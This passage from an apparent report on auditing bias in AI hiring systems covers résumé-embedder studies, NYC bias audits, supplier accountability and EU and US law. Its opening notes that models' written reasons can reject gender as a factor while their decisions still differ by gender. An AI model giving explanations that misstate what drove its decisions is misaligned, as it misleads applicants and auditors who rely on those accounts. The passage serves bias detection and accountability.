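Written reasons must be compared differently. Searching them for words about gender or race takes little effort and occasionally finds something, but finding nothing is very weak evidence of fairness. Even an explicit rejection of gender as a reason proves little, since some agents in Chataigner's chains wrote one and still reversed their decisions.

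The firm can learn more by counting how often the model's reasons describe the same fact differently in the two versions of a résumé. Suppose 200 of its résumé pairs mention part-time work. In 50 pairs, the model's reasons list it as a weakness only under the woman's name, and in 20 only under the man's. McNemar's test works for these counts as well as for decisions, and gives a p-value below 0.001. This would be good evidence that the model evaluates part-time work more negatively for women, even if every explanation looks reasonable and none mentions gender.

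## Audits of hiring systems and the duties of suppliers and users

A hiring firm can log its own pipeline and rerun résumés through it, but researchers, regulators and rejected applicants usually can't. Most outside evidence therefore comes from tests of similar components, an employment service's records, or audits that employers publish.

### Résumé retrieval with off-the-shelf embedders

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tests the pipeline's first step with three embedders that anyone can download. These are E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, all built on the language model Mistral 7B. The documents were 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including accountants, engineers and secondary school teachers.

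The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé. Every applicant had the surname Williams, which about equal numbers of Black and white Americans have. There were 20 first names for each of four groups, including Latisha and Ebony for Black women and John and Joe for white men. For each job description, the software ranked the résumés by their similarity to it and kept the top 10%. If names made no difference, each group would supply an equal share of the selected résumés. Three embedders and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison.

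| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women and white men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

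These percentages are shares of tests. A test counts as favouring white names even if the groups' selection rates differ only slightly, so 85.1% does not mean that white applicants received 85% of the places. The exact count is also unclear, because 8.6% of 27 is not a whole number. Within each race, women's names were favoured in more tests than men's, which is hard to reconcile with the overall preference for men. The top 10% begins at a different similarity score in each pool of résumés, which may explain part of the conflict.

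The result for race depends on how the researchers chose the names. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally frequent names instead, the embedders favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The embedders therefore seem to respond to how common a name is, as well as to the group it suggests. The main test is closer to what real applicants would experience, because their names differ in frequency, but the equal-frequency test is better for finding out whether the embedder associates race itself with suitability for a job.

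Gender affected the results more often when résumés were shorter. When a résumé contained only a name and a job title, 85.2% of the gender tests showed a significant difference, compared with 63% for full résumés. A firm that embeds short summaries instead of whole résumés should test the summaries.

The direction of these results also does not carry over to current models that write text. Of the 13 such models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), only GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the oldest, favoured white and male candidates.

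### People who follow biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a hiring system's biased recommendations, as a firm might expect its recruiters to do. The study recruited 528 people online, who had four minutes in each scenario to choose three of five male candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone who chose only qualified candidates had to favour one group.

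The researchers simulated the recommendations. For "moderate" bias, they ran résumés through the three embedders from the 2024 study and recommended white candidates about as often as the embedders had preferred them. They also reversed these rates to favour the other group. For "severe" bias, they recommended candidates from only one group.

For high-status jobs, participants without recommendations chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the recommendations were moderately biased towards white candidates and 90% when they were severely biased. When the recommendations favoured the other group, it fell to 25% with moderate bias and 9% with severe bias. Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. Even people who called the recommendations poor often followed them, and previous hiring experience made no clear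 difference.

The candidates were equally qualified, however, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. Recruiters might resist more when the advice favours a visibly weaker candidate. The experiment shows that human review can pass on an embedder's bias, but it can't show how often this happens in actual hiring. A firm can find out by giving recruiters the same candidates with and without recommendations and comparing their choices.

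### Records from a complete hiring service

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines how Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers, from the receipt of a vacancy to the employer's decision. The agency's analysts turn each vacancy into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analysts choose a shortlist. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

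Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

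For salaries below €15,000, the ratio was 1.010. An auditor who compared only the people entering and leaving the system would have missed the shortfall in better-paid and full-time work. The apparent equality in hiring is uncertain because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect employers' decisions after sending them a shortlist.

The records are not enough to determine which part of the service caused the differences, because they contain no information on candidates' skills or experience and nobody recorded the analysts' search terms. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but Barcelona Activa has no record of how often they did so. The company did not disclose how its matching works, so the audit is evidence about a whole hiring service, not language models in particular.

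Galdón-Clavell also found that nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them. Either way, selection rates can't reveal their absence, because the rates cover only people in the data.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit from one year would have been a poor guide to another. Overall shortlisting rates halved in the same period, from about 18% to 9%, but this explains only part of the narrowing. If both groups' rates had halved, the gap would still have been over 3 points.

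### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial hiring software. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

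The auditor must divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The groups are sexes, races or ethnicities, and combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio below four-fifths and keep using the tool.

Measuring bias at the median can be misleading. Suppose the hiring firm's language model scored all 1,000 applicants, 500 men and 500 women, and 250 of each scored above the median. The published ratio would be 1. But if the firm interviewed the 85 highest scorers, and these were 55 men and 30 women, the interview rates would be 11% and 6%, a ratio of 0.55. The audit would be accurate at the median but would not measure the disparity at the cut-off for interviews.

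### Compliance and the quality of published audits

Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 5%. A missing report does not prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

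Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself audits hiring systems.

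Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, and none of the low ratios came from comparing the sexes alone. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because Wright's 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, and if 4% were low, that would be about one per report.

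Many audits reveal little about the employer that published them. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers use different cut-offs. An employer could therefore publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on HireVue's tools probably shared results from the same analyses.

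Auditors may also use invented data when too little real data exists, as they did in 16% of the reports. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could not be used to measure bias in the hiring system.

Missing information about applicants' race or sex affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by assigning all x applicants of unknown background to one group at a time. If that group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, its true selection rate lies within these limits:

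s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose an audit lists 1,000 women, of whom 100 were selected, and 300 people of unknown sex. The women's rate could be anywhere from 7.7%, if all 300 were women who weren't selected, to 30.8%, if all 300 were women who were. If the men's rate is 10%, the ratio could be as low as 0.77 or as high as 3.08. Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are assumed to have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones. The second assumption is more plausible, but an employer can't show that it is correct without knowing who the unknown applicants are.

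### Responsibility divided among suppliers

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, explain why better arithmetic would not solve the whole problem. Their argument, based on a review of research and law, is that dependencies between components create four difficulties, which they call "convolutions":

- *Evaluation*: a résumé parser, a ranking model and a cut-off may each look unbiased alone and discriminate together.
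- *Attribution*: after someone detects a bias, each company sees only its own component and can't identify the cause.
- *Remediation*: the employer is legally responsible for the decision, but only the supplier can change the model.
- *Accountability*: nobody has both the information and the control needed to make the whole system fair.

Suppliers may also choose different definitions of fairness, such as ignoring gender or equalising selection rates, so an employer cannot tell from their separate reports how fair the combined system is. Local Law 144 does not settle whether "the tool" means one model or the whole system, and it places obligations on employers but none on suppliers.

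Sharma and Molamohammadi claim that even with full cooperation, no single party could see enough to audit the integrated system. This seems too strong for a firm that connects the components itself. In the earlier example, the hiring firm used its logs to attribute 28 of 30 extra rejections of women to the entailment model, without knowing anything about the model's weights. The claim fits better when an employer buys a finished service and sees only the final list. Remediation remains difficult in both cases, because finding the faulty model does not give the firm the power to retrain it.

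The paper recommends settling some of these duties in the contract between supplier and employer. The supplier would disclose which definition of fairness its component uses and announce updates, and the employer would record the version and cut-offs used for each decision. The contract would also specify who must correct a bias, by when, and who pays. The paper does not test whether these proposals reduce discrimination.

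### Many employers relying on the same model

Even a perfect audit of one employer would miss the harm that arises when several employers reject the same qualified people. Suppose four employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all four reject only 0.16% of qualified applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same model with the same cut-off, all four reject 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing one employer would produce the same result.

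Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenization*. They measure it by comparing the observed rate of shared failure with the rate that independence would produce:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

In the example, the value is 0.20/0.0016, or 125. A value of 1 would mean that the systems' failures coincide no more often than chance predicts. In the experiments, training systems on the same data reliably increased homogenization. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

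The embedding models Wilson and Caliskan tested share an ancestor, but in the main tests of race and gender, only E5 favoured Black names for any occupation and only GritLM favoured women's names for any. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a further trained version of E5, yet it did not favour Black names in any of those tests. Models with a common base can therefore have different biases, so a firm can't predict from ancestry alone which applicants two systems will both reject.

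Sharing a model can do harm even if the model treats all groups equally. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied firms that hire in turn from the same candidates. When two firms share a ranking, the second takes the next name on the same list, so one mistake can affect both. Firms that make their own assessments are more likely to make different mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some conditions, each firm does better by using the more accurate shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

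Buying models from different suppliers may do little to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also agreed closely across companies. The study included a résumé-screening task, and the results of its hiring simulation matched theoretical predictions.

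Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in commercial services for recognising images, speech and text, where every available service failed on some of the same inputs. None of these studies followed real applicants from one employer to another. That would require linking each person's applications across companies, which New York's pooled audits do not do because they report totals by group. A large supplier that processes applications for many employers is best placed to check for this pattern in hiring, but the law does not require it to.

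### Duties to disclose under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Most duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell. The duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

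The Act calls the company that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. The main duties to pass on information are as follows:

| Who must inform | Whom | About what | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Companies that build it into their systems | Capabilities, limitations, and the type and origin of training data | August 2025 |
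| Supplier of any component of a high-risk system | The system's provider | The information, access and help that a written agreement must specify | December 2027 |
| Provider of a high-risk hiring system | The employer | Instructions for use, including accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | December 2027 |
| Employer | Applicants | That it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them | December 2027 |
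| Employer | The provider and the authorities | Risks and serious incidents that it discovers in use | December 2027 |

If the hiring firm operated in the EU, it would probably be both provider and deployer, because it assembled the pipeline for its own use. It could not leave the provider's duties to its three suppliers. Those duties include checking whether the data it uses to train or test the system has biases that could lead to discrimination.

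A company that builds a hiring system on a general-purpose model may receive little information about the model's biases. The EU AI Act requires the model's developer to document its methods for detecting bias in training data in a file for regulators. The list of what the developer must give to companies that build on the model covers the type and origin of the data and how the developer prepared it, but does not mention bias tests.

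The embedder and the entailment model probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. The criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines are that a model took a very large amount of computation to train and can generate language, images or video. The Act relies on written agreements to cover other components, but it exempts suppliers who publish those components under a free and open-source licence. A firm that downloads bart-large-mnli therefore can't use this rule to demand a bias report from the model's developer, and has to test the model itself.

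### US claims against software suppliers

US law has no equivalent set of duties for the whole supply chain. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and it prohibits discriminatory use, according to a legal note by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). For suppliers, the main question is whether anti-discrimination laws written for employers also apply to the companies that sell them software.

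The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him. In July 2024 the court let his claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent proceed, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting or advancing candidates to its software, but dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age discrimination claim.

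Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But the agency theory would partly close the gap that Sharma and Molamohammadi describe, because the company that can change the model could also be liable for its effects. The collective claim covers many employers' decisions in a single case, which an audit of one employer can't do. To succeed, the applicants will need evidence that Workday's recommendations, and not each employer's own settings, caused the difference.

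Two job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in California in January 2026. They claim that its scores count as consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which was written for credit and background checks. If the courts agree, applicants would have a right to see the information behind such a report and dispute errors in it, even without evidence of discrimination.
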